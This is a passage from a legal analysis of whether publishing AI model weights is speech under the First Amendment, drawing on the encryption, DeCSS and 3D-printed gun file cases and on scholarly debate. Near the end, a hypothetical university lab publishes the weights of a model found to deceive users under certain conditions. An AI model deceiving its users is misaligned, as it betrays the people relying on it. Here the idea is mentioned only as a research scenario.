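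Bernstein still thought the rules were too burdensome and filed a new complaint in January 2002. At a hearing that October, the Justice Department's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. He assured the court that officials did not want collaborating researchers to email the government every time they changed an algorithm. Judge Patel ended the case in 2003.

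Accounts of how Bernstein's suit ended differ. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, announced in October that Patel had relied on the government's promises and dismissed the suit, and McCullagh (2003) reported the same for CNET News. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* instead records a judgment for the government on July 8 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a real injury that would entitle him to sue. The timeline on Bernstein's site gives the reason as a lack of ripeness, meaning that the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide.

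Whichever account is right, Patel found no live threat against Bernstein and did not decide whether the revised rules were constitutional. The government kept the rules but promised not to enforce them against him. Bernstein quotes Patel as writing that he could return to court if the government made "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him over a specific activity.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, which fairly describes its influence. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even on the same court, and Commerce long ago replaced the rules she struck down.

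### Junger v. Daley: the opinion that still counts

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. He sued in 1996. In 1997, the Commerce Department told him that he needed a licence for four of the five programs he had submitted. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic version would need a licence if it included controlled software. Junger continued the suit without applying for a licence.

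Junger lost at first, in 1998, when Judge Gwin held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that people usually export it to transfer the ability to encrypt, much as they would export encryption hardware. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* on April 4, 2000. Chief Judge Martin wrote that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

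Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The analogy extends protection to specialised languages, but it still depends on somebody being able to read them. He also cited the Supreme Court's view that Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse are protected, even though neither has a message that is easy to put into words.

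Martin's treatment of function is the most lasting contribution of the three cases. Gwin had relied on the code's function to decide that the First Amendment did not apply. Martin considered function later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for the restriction. Under his approach, code that does something is still protected, but what it does may give the government a better reason to regulate it. For example, a program that can hide a terrorist's messages is still speech, but the government can cite that capability when it defends the rule.

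Unlike Richey, Martin expected the government to provide evidence. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but he cited the Supreme Court's requirement that the government show that the harms are real and that the rule will reduce them. The record did not settle whether the government could show this for encryption.

The appeals court also did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. The Commerce Department had amended them after oral argument, so the court sent the case back for the trial court to examine the new version and decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge. The opinion discussed intermediate scrutiny without formally choosing a level of review. Junger established that the First Amendment protects source code, but the ruling did not give him the right to post his programs.

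### Is code speech?

In a 2026 article against the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, EFF wrote that its challenges in the 1990s had helped establish that "code is speech", and it argued that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns, but the 1990s rulings support a narrower claim than EFF makes.

| Ruling | What the court held | Does it bind any court today? | What it says about material people cannot read |
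|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn*, trial court, 1996 | The government could require a licence for the disk, even if the code on it was speech | No | Nothing decided; Richey left open even source code without comments |
| *Bernstein*, trial court, 1996 and 1997 | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint | No | The piano-roll comparison favours protection, but Snuffle was readable source code |
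| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit panel, 1999 | Cryptographers' source code is expressive, and the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion | No, the court withdrew the opinion | Expressly no opinion on object code |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Source code is protected, and its function counts when a court weighs the restriction | Yes, in federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee | Nothing decided; the reasoning relies on programmers who can read the code |

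The slogan is most accurate for source code that programmers write and read, and even for source code, only one of the three cases left an appeals court ruling that still binds judges. Fletcher thought that much software is not expressive, and the only support in these cases for protecting material that people can't read is Patel's comparison with a piano roll. Later cases dealt with other kinds of code, but a developer who relies on the encryption cases alone would have to persuade a court to extend them from source code to weights.

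The word "speech" can also mislead people into thinking that the government may not interfere. Karn lost even though the judge assumed that his disk was speech. Bernstein won mainly because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and had no firm deadline, and he might have lost if the licensing system had been clearer and faster. EFF similarly argues that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. That is a stronger argument against the Fable letter than the slogan is, but a court would have to find that the letter restricted speech before applying the Bernstein panel's reasoning.

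## How have courts treated other kinds of code since then?

Since 2000, US courts have generally accepted that computer code can be speech, but people who publish it have mostly lost their cases. When judges have tested a restriction against the First Amendment, they have usually upheld it if it targeted what the code does when run. The main cases concern files for 3D-printed guns, which are the closest parallel to model weights, and programs that unlock copyrighted films.

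| Ruling | What the government restricted | Free-speech test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | Posting or linking to a program that unlocks DVDs | Intermediate scrutiny | Restriction upheld |
| *Defense Distributed*, Texas trial court, 2015 | Posting gun files online without an export licence | Intermediate scrutiny | Temporary relief refused |
| *Defense Distributed*, Fifth Circuit, 2016 | The same | None | Refusal affirmed on other grounds |
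| *Green*, D.C. Circuit, 2022 | Code that gets around copy protection on video | Intermediate scrutiny | Temporary relief refused |
| *Green*, D.C. Circuit, 2024 | The same law, challenged on its face | None, because the court saw a rule about conduct | Challenge rejected |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Giving gun files to unlicensed people in New Jersey | None | Complaint dismissed |

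Only two of these appeals rulings, *Corley* and the first *Green* decision, applied a free-speech test to a restriction, and both were about copyright. The government's wins in the gun cases are therefore weaker evidence of what the First Amendment allows than they seem.

### Corley and the DVD program

In the 1990s, film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player to write DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption. Johansen apparently wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player, but DeCSS also let anyone copy a film.

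Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about DeCSS for its website. He attached the source code and object code, because he thought his readers would want to see the evidence, and linked to other sites that had the program. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids offering the public any technology designed mainly to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. After a trial, Judge Kaplan ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. In 2001, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the order.

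Judge Newman, who wrote the opinion, went further than the encryption cases in recognising code as speech. He thought a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. The evidence also showed that experienced programmers can often read object code. In his view, instructions to a computer are speech if they also convey information that a person can understand. This test helps publishers of object code, but only if someone can learn something by reading the code.

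Newman then explained why the government could restrict DeCSS even though it was speech. Corley had compared code to a blueprint or a recipe. Newman replied that a blueprint achieves nothing until a person understands it and acts on it, whereas a program can work after one click. The DMCA applied to DeCSS because the program could unlock DVDs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from it. Newman compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be just as valid if some of the keys had slogans on them. He therefore found the rule content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

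The rule passed easily because Newman found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and that Corley had not suggested any less restrictive way to stop DeCSS from spreading around the world. Hundreds of other sites had posted the program, and there was only indirect evidence that it had led to piracy, but neither fact helped Corley. Like *Karn*, the ruling makes it harder for a developer to rely on the argument that similar models are already online.

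The government would find it harder to establish the other half of the argument, the link between publication and harm. Kaplan reasoned that once a program like DeCSS is available, people will certainly use it to copy films, and each of them can pass on both the program and the films. One can predict just as safely that somebody will misuse a powerful open model, but the harms that governments cite to justify restricting weights, such as a biological attack, are much rarer and harder to predict than film piracy.

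The ban on linking was a closer question because a link both tells readers where something is and takes them there. Kaplan worried that site owners would stop linking to anything if they could be liable for what was on the linked site. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and created the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a demanding test.

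Corley argued that posting a link was like a newspaper printing the address of a bookshop that sells obscene books. Newman answered that the authorities can act against a bookshop before it has sold many copies, but a linked file is available worldwide before anyone can intervene. The same reasoning could apply to a website that only lists restricted models and where to download them.

### Green, Tornado Cash and the difference between reading and running code

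The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered the DMCA in a case that began in 2016. Matthew Green, a computer science professor, wanted to publish an academic book about security with example code. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device that could get around HDCP, a form of copy protection for digital video, and to publish its code, according to Midpage's *Matthew Green v. DOJ*.

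The government conceded at oral argument that Green's book would not break the law, according to the Free State Foundation (2022), a think tank that supports the law. The court therefore found in December 2022 that Green faced no credible threat of prosecution, but that Huang did. It treated Huang's code as speech, which nobody disputed, but refused to suspend the law for him while the case continued. Judge Tatel's reasoning was close to Newman's, as the title of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does* suggests.

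In August 2024 the same court rejected Green and Huang's facial challenge to the law. They had argued that the DMCA prevented too many lawful uses of copyrighted works, and that it imposed a prior restraint by having the Librarian of Congress decide every three years which kinds of circumvention to allow. The court held that the law regulates conduct rather than speech, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*. The Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief defending the law, emphasises that the court compared the ban on circumvention to a ban on trespass. The comparison fits breaking a digital lock better than it fits publishing a description of how to break one.

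Courts made a similar distinction in cases about Tornado Cash, software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2022. In 2023 Judge Pitman, a federal trial judge in Texas, rejected a First Amendment challenge by some of its users. He accepted that code is generally protected speech, but pointed out that Americans could still study the code and teach with it, even though they could not run it to make payments. In the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers, a New York judge relied on *Corley* in 2024 when she rejected his free-speech argument for dismissing the charges.

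The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the Tornado Cash sanctions in November 2024 because it found that self-running programs nobody can alter or control are not property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It did not decide the free-speech question. The sanctions resemble a ban on using a model more than a ban on publishing one, because people remained free to post the code.

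### The gun files and the export rules

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that wants to give everyone access to guns. In 2012 it began posting files that let almost anyone with a 3D printer make a gun or gun part, as Davis explained in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The best-known files are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. People downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times.

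In May 2013 the State Department told the company to remove the files, because posting them online might count as exporting technical data about weapons without a licence. The company complied and asked for an official ruling. Nearly two years later, the department ruled that six of the original files needed a licence, according to Lawfare.

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let the company publish while the case continued. Pitman, who later heard the Tornado Cash challenge, refused. He accepted for the purposes of the motion that the files were speech, but found the export rules content-neutral and thought they would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. An important reason was that the company could still share its files inside the United States in ways that did not make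 them available abroad. He also found that national security outweighed the company's interest in publishing immediately.

In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one, but only on that last ground. Davis reasoned that if the company lost now and won later, its rights would have been violated temporarily, whereas if it won now and lost later, the files would stay online "essentially forever" and the harm to national security would be just as lasting. He took no position on whether the files were speech or whether the export rules were constitutional, so the decision did not approve Pitman's free-speech analysis.

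Davis's comparison applies at least as strongly to weights. But it also favours the government in almost any dispute about putting information online. Under it, the publisher's loss counts as temporary however long the case lasts, and Defense Distributed had already waited more than three years.

Judge Jones dissented. She thought strict scrutiny should apply because the department restricted files about guns and ignored files about jewellery or kitchen supplies. She also denied that the files worked at the push of a button, since a user needs a printer, plastic, some skill and other software to turn the design into printer movements. Some parts of the Liberator also need acetone treatment to work. In her view the files differed "only in degree" from blueprints, and *Corley* did not apply because DeCSS was a complete key. She accepted that controlling arms exports is a compelling interest,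 but thought that requiring a licence from everyone who posts technical information about guns online restricted far too much lawful speech.

Jones had some support on her court, but the full court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, according to the order and dissent by Davis and Elrod. The Supreme Court then declined to take the case.

### The 2018 settlement and the state suits

The government had won at each stage, but in the summer of 2018 it settled. The State Department agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files and to change the export rules. Washington and several other states sued, and Judge Lasnik of the federal court in Seattle blocked the arrangement at the end of July. He relied on administrative law, finding that the department had skipped a required step and had not properly explained why it changed its position. He thought the company's free-speech interest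 was limited because it could still mail or email the files within the country.

In 2020 the federal government moved control of most of these files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence to post gun files online in a form that a machine can use. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the transfer in 2021, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. None of these rulings decided whether the government may stop an American from publishing the files.

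### New Jersey and the newest test

Also in 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing gun files for state residents, and the legislature then passed a law against sharing them, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. The law makes it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey except licensed gun manufacturers digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and screened out New Jersey customers while it spent years arguing about whether a court in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case.

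On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously ruled for the state. Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment can apply to code but does not apply to "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone seeking protection must show that the restriction affects a use of the code that expresses or communicates ideas. Under the ruling, judges should consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

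Krause rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that the Sixth Circuit had relied on in *Junger*. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine perform a task. She also reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect something merely because it can communicate. She cited law professor Orin Kerr's example that kicking someone in the shins conveys the idea of a kick very well, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. She also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products even though they are full of information.

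Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed many kinds of files without explaining which ones the New Jersey law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, were plainly outside the law. The trial court had invited the company to add details, but the company declined. Krause did not decide whether design files for guns are speech or which level of scrutiny would apply.

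*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores 2026), the company's request for Supreme Court review, argues that Krause's approach conflicts with *Junger*. The *Junger* court considered the code's function only when it weighed the government's reasons. Krause considers function first, so a publisher can lose before the government has to justify anything. The petition seems right about this conflict, but it is less convincing when it cites the 2022 *Green* decision as evidence of a consensus among appeals courts, since nobody in that case disputed that code was speech.

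Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That may be true for a company that can produce detailed evidence of how people use its code to communicate.

Krause's test has already influenced a court outside the Third Circuit. In February 2026, California and San Francisco sued a group of websites over gun files. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reports that one defendant, the Florida company CTRLPew, sued back on free-speech grounds. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and refused CTRLPew temporary relief because the complaint did not contain enough facts, according to Blackman and Flores.

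In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the New Jersey case. The Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the company's petition, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court asked for a response. By early December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case. Even if it does, it might address only the petition's other question, about which court should have heard the dispute.

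### How far weights resemble gun files

Defense Distributed's gun files and model weights are both data files that do nothing on their own. Defense Distributed described its files as "mere information stores" that do not run themselves, and a developer could say the same of weights. Jones's point about the extra software and equipment would also help the developer. But ready-made programs can now let people run a downloaded model with a few clicks, which would make it easier for a judge to follow Newman.

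Unlike a general-purpose model, a gun file has one main use. New Jersey can ban people from sharing instructions for printing a pistol without affecting instructions for printing a chair. A general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack can also write letters and translate articles, and a ban on publishing its weights would stop people from downloading it for any purpose. This makes it harder to argue that the ban burdens little more speech than necessary. A specialised model trained to design toxins would be much closer to a gun file in this respect.

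The outputs also differ, since a 3D printer produces an object and a language model mostly produces text. If the government fears that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, its concern is information that a book could also contain. The government could not so easily claim, as in *Corley*, to be indifferent to what the material communicates. That claim would be stronger for a model that breaks into computers by itself, because the danger would come from what the model does.

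A gun designer has a stronger case on readability than a developer who publishes model weights. An engineer can open a design file, see the part on a screen, measure it and improve it, so the file can communicate a design even if nobody prints it. A person who opens a file of weights sees only numbers. Under Krause's test, the developer would need other evidence that publishing them communicates something.

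## Is publishing model weights speech?

No court has decided whether publishing model weights is speech, and legal scholars disagree. Weights can be speech even though a machine calculated them, but the slogan "code is speech" does not prove that they are. A developer who publishes weights so that other researchers can study the model has a good claim to protection. A company that publishes them mainly as a product has a much weaker claim, although the people who use the model may also have rights. A law that restricted models because of the opinions in their output would probably be unconstitutional even if weights in general are not speech. Because the question is open, Vagle recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing system.

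### The test for expressive conduct

Courts treat writing, music and painting as speech without requiring proof that they convey a message. They are more careful with conduct, because a person can mean something by almost any act. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), courts consider whether a person intended to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the act were very likely to understand it. In May 1970, days after US troops entered Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State, a Seattle student hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The Court applied this test and overturned his conviction for misusing the flag. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), it used the same test to protect a man who burned a flag in protest during a party convention.

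Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that weights fail both parts of this test, because no developer designs them to convey a particular message and nobody who looks at them would understand one. This seems right for an ordinary release. A person who downloads Llama receives no message from Meta, except perhaps that Meta is willing to release the model.

Publishers would reply that this is the wrong test, because a file of numbers is closer to writing than to conduct. They can cite *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in Boston's St Patrick's Day parade. The Supreme Court said there that "a narrow, succinctly articulable message is not a condition of constitutional protection", because such a condition would leave abstract paintings unprotected. But people can respond to an abstract painting without being able to say what it means, while nobody responds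 to a file of weights until a program runs it. *Hurley* therefore helps a publisher only if running a model counts as a way of perceiving its weights, much as playing a record is a way of hearing what is recorded on it.

### What people can learn from weights

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that weights are not human expression because nobody writes them and nobody can read them. The example of a very small model shows that one of these reasons is stronger than the other.

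Suppose a program learns to filter spam by checking three things about each email. It trains on thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and arrives at these weights:

| What the filter checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The message contains "free money" | +3 |
| Each link in the message | +1 |
| The sender is in the user's address book | −4 |

The filter adds up the weights that apply and blocks any message that scores more than 2. A stranger's email with "free money" and one link scores 4, so the filter blocks it. The same email from a friend scores 0 and gets through.

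No person chose these numbers, but anyone can learn from them that a link is much weaker evidence of spam than the phrase "free money", and that a known sender exactly cancels out the phrase and one link together. If a researcher printed the table in a journal, a court would surely treat it as speech. Scientific papers are full of numbers that software calculated, such as estimates of how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. A court therefore could not deny the weights protection merely because nobody wrote them.

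A stronger argument against treating weights as speech contrasts them with scientific estimates. A scientist who publishes an estimate presents it as a claim about the world, but a developer does not claim anything with each of a trillion weights and usually could not say what any of them is for. This argument depends mostly on whether people can read weights.

Layers, rather than size alone, make weights unreadable. If the filter had one weight for every word in a dictionary, the list would fill a book, but a reader could still look up "lottery" and see how much it adds to the score. Suppose instead that the filter first combines the words into a hundred intermediate scores and then combines those into a verdict. Training sets the weights for both steps, and nobody names the intermediate scores. A reader can see that "lottery" adds 0.7 to score 37, but not what score 37 measures. To find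 out, an engineer would have to run many emails through the filter and see which ones raise that score.

A large language model has dozens of layers like this. A person reading one weight per second would need about 50,000 years to get through DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and would still understand almost nothing. So the large model differs from the small filter partly in kind, but the difference comes more from the unnamed steps in the middle than from the number of weights.

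Interpretability research tries to work out what those middle steps represent. In 2024, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power just to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. Researchers have since made progress, but Mark and Scher wrote in *Governing AI R&D* in September 2025 that the field still largely did not understand how models work inside. In March 2025, an Anthropic team studied how one of its models completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they swapped in the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In November 2025, an OpenAI team trained small models with nearly all their weights set to zero,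 and could then follow the steps behind some simple tasks.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can ever read weights. A court that relied on unreadability alone would be relying on a fact that research may change. However, the researchers in these studies learned by experiment rather than by reading a file. The Anthropic team ran the model, interfered with it and watched what happened. Biologists study mice the same way, so being open to this kind of study does not make something speech.

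A model's weights file is both the information that researchers study and what a computer runs to produce the model's output. Scientists publish a virus's genome as a string of letters, but the virus itself is a separate, physical thing that the government can lock up. Because a weights file is both, the two sides can each describe it accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about whether publishing it is speech.

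### Function, skyscrapers and padlocks

Rozenshtein also makes an argument that would apply even if people learned to read weights. He says that people use weights mainly to make a machine do something, and that code is speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He accepts that there is no clear dividing line, but places weights well on the functional side.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion, calling weights "predominantly functional" and describing their release as conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that somebody might steal or misuse. This last point gives their conclusion little support, because people also steal unpublished film scripts, which are obviously speech.

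The main weakness of this position is that appeals courts have not asked whether function outweighs expression. *Junger* and *Corley* both treated plainly functional code as speech, and even Judge Krause, in the New Jersey gun-file case, excluded only "purely functional code". These rulings do not require a developer to prove that weights are mostly expressive, but Krause's test does require the developer to show that the restriction affects some real communicative use.

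Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's training and inference algorithms, because people write these in a readable language, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably does not protect the model's weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They compare weights to object code, but they overstate the precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit found object code inexpressive, because the judges expressly left that question open.

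They also compare a model to a skyscraper. A skyscraper may be beautiful, and its plans let architects and engineers exchange ideas, but the First Amendment does not protect its lift shafts and fire exits. This is a good reason to let a city set building standards, but the power to require more fire exits does not by itself allow the city to forbid the architect to publish the plans. The comparison supports a ban on publishing weights only if weights are more like the building than the plans, which is the point in dispute.

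Orin Kerr raises a stronger objection, which Rozenshtein quotes at length. Criticising *Junger*'s reasoning that source code lets programmers exchange ideas, Kerr argued that everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, everything would be speech. For example, the best way to explain a new padlock design is to give someone the padlock and let them take it apart, and robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery.

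Kerr's objection defeats the argument that publishing weights is speech because it is the best way to show people how a model works. The objection is weaker against *Junger* itself, because programmers do use source code to explain methods to each other, while engineers seldom send each other padlocks for that purpose. It also doesn't answer the argument that weights convey something other than information about themselves.

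Paradis (2024) makes that argument in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He says weights are data rather than instructions, because the computer follows the inference code and the code works on the weights. He would let the government regulate algorithms fairly freely, because they are instructions for doing something, but would require it to meet strict scrutiny before restricting a language model's weights, which is nearly the reverse of Mark and Scher's view.

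Paradis is right about the engineering, since a developer can keep the same inference code and load different weights. But this also weakens his argument, because if changing only the weights turns a mediocre programmer into an expert hacker, the weights largely determine what the machine does. The files in the gun cases were also data that other software had to process, and that did not help their publisher. A court is unlikely to give weights more protection than source code merely because engineers call weights data.

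### Weights as an edited collection

Paradis mainly argues that a language model's weights are a compilation of other people's speech. Developers train the model on books, articles and websites, and carefully choose what to include and how much each source should count. Copyright law protects compilations for the judgment used in selecting and arranging their contents, even if someone else owns those contents. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of others' speech is expressive, and applied this to social media companies that use algorithms to choose and rank posts. Paradis asks why a developer should lose that protection by encoding the compilation as weights.

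He responds to the problem of readability by arguing that nearly all electronic speech is unreadable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, and a digital photograph is a list of numbers until software decodes it. He accepts that a language model changes its material far more than a music file does, and that it usually does not convey a specific idea as a sentence does. But he finds nothing in existing law that makes these differences matter.

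His argument about encoding is persuasive, because a novel compressed into numbers that only a machine could read would still be a novel. But a disc player plays the song the band recorded, whereas a language model usually produces text that was not in its training data, in response to a question the developer never saw. A model can repeat some passages from its training data, but few people download one to read them.

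*Moody* also concerns presenting a compilation to an audience, so choosing the material carefully is not enough unless something of the choice reaches that audience. A Facebook user sees the posts that Facebook has selected. A person who downloads Llama does not see the books and websites that Meta selected, and cannot recover most of them from the weights. The spam filter's training emails were all speech, and a person chose them, but nobody would call its three weights a collection of emails.

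Paradis's best evidence that a developer's message reaches users is a thought experiment in which one model is trained only on transcripts from Fox News and another only on transcripts from MSNBC, a rival channel with opposite politics. Users would notice that the two models gave very different answers. The Chinese Communist Party has released a chatbot with its own model to represent "Xi Jinping Thought", the official philosophy of China's leader. A developer who builds a model to promote a point of view intends to convey a message, and users are likely to understand it. That model might pass even the *Spence* test, although a court would have to accept that people receive the message by running the weights.

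General-purpose models are harder to describe this way, because their developers want them to discuss almost anything. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein give the example of ChatGPT explaining how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. ChatGPT may also say that Paul was the best Beatle, even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. They argue that such a model is a tool people use to express themselves, and that the First Amendment protects tools less strongly than speech.

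Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, replies that an editor does not have to agree with or foresee everything they publish. The parade organisers in *Hurley* let almost anyone march, excluding only a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. Barthold argues that the First Amendment would have protected the parade even if they had excluded nobody. He adds that companies shape a model at several stages, from choosing training data to rewarding certain behaviour. When Google's Gemini drew black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, critics blamed Google, and Google changed the model.

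Developers can now also offer courts written evidence of their choices about what a model should convey. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. A 2026 Lawfare article describes such documents as both a published statement of the company's values and a way of controlling the model. The government would reply that keeping the weights private does not stop anyone from publishing or reading the constitution.

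Barthold is defending the outputs of models, however, and most of his argument applies equally to closed models. A company that runs a model on its own servers makes the same editorial choices and delivers the same answers. If the government banned it from publishing the weights but let it keep selling access, it could still communicate the same content through the model's outputs. His argument is much stronger for a developer who cannot afford to run a service and can reach people only by publishing the weights.

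The editorial argument is strongest against a law that targets models for the opinions in their output. In 2025 the Trump administration issued an order against "woke AI", but it covered only models that the federal government uses. Barthold thinks the order may be lawful for that reason, and asks readers to imagine a similar rule that applied to everyone. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts would rightly strike down a law against AI systems criticising the government. Suppose Congress banned the publication of weights for any model whose output disputes the official account of a war. The ban's purpose would be to suppress an opinion, and a court could recognise that problem without deciding whether weights are normally speech. A ban on models that can help make a pathogen would not have that defect, though it might have other constitutional defects.

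### Weights as information

Publishers can avoid the argument about editing by claiming that weights are information. Their best case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to target sales pitches. Vermont restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing. An appeals court in a similar case had called such records a commodity with no more claim to protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court struck down the law and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Barthold quotes the Court's remark that facts "are the beginning point for much of the speech" that matters most.

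*Sorrell* helps publishers because the prescription records in that case were data that a business bought for a practical purpose. But the Court said only that there was a strong argument that the records were speech. It did not have to decide the question, because Vermont's law singled out marketing and the companies that did it. And unlike a single weight in a large model, which does not state any fact about the world that a reader could check, the records contained facts that a salesperson could read and use, such as how often a doctor prescribed a particular drug.

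Scientific data may be a better comparison than pharmacy records, and Rozenshtein raises it himself. The raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is as hard to read as a file of weights, and he concedes that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. He does not deny that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but he argues that people mainly use weights to run a model and rarely as a description of anything.

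This distinction is sensible, but it concedes that numbers can be speech even if people need a computer to make sense of them, which weakens the claim that weights can't be speech because nobody can read them. It also depends on how the weights are used, so protection may differ between a researcher and a business. Paradis treats models of protein folding or of the board game Go as scientific data and claims special protection only for language models. This is awkward for biology, where a model that designs proteins could be both more dangerous than a chatbot and more useful to scientists as data.

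The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, combines several of these arguments in its comment to NTIA (CDT, 2024). It concedes that weights are not code and that people cannot understand them directly, which it says "may prove to be an important distinction". But it argues that weights are more expressive than encryption software because they reflect a vast amount of human language or imagery. It says users can "read" them with inference software to get material for creative, educational or scientific work. CDT had also signed a letter with Mozilla and other groups warning that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue" (quoted in Rozenshtein).

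CDT's concession is more careful than the slogan that code is speech. Its use of the word "read" is less convincing, because a user who asks a model for a poem reads the poem. The poem's value is a reason to protect the user's access to the model, but it has little bearing on whether the developer spoke by uploading the file. EFF's 2026 article has the same problem. It mainly argues that people need AI tools to speak and innovate, and the models it defends were closed. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise says that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. A court could accept the claim about use and reject the one about publication.

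### Publishing for research, as a product and in protest

If protection depends on how people use weights, a court cannot give one answer for every release. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a similar view of AI systems generally at a panel in Congress in September 2026. She said that some of what developers do is expressive and that "there's no extreme answer" (NetCaucus 2026, transcript).

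**Sharing research.** A university laboratory might train a model, find that it deceives users under certain conditions, and publish the weights with a paper. The laboratory would be communicating with other scientists, who need the weights to test its finding. They could not test it through a company's website, which usually gives them answers without access to the model's internal steps. Publishing weights for this purpose fits Krause's test well and resembles the cryptographers' use of source code in Bernstein's case.

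The government could reply that the paper is the speech and the weights are laboratory equipment, like an astronomer's telescope. This is Kerr's padlock argument again, but it is less convincing here because the paper makes claims about these particular weights, and the weights are the evidence for those claims. An astronomer makes claims about the stars, which other astronomers can check with their own telescopes. The government could also reply that the laboratory can share the weights privately with qualified researchers. That may be a good reason to uphold a narrow restriction, but it does not show that publishing the weights is not speech.

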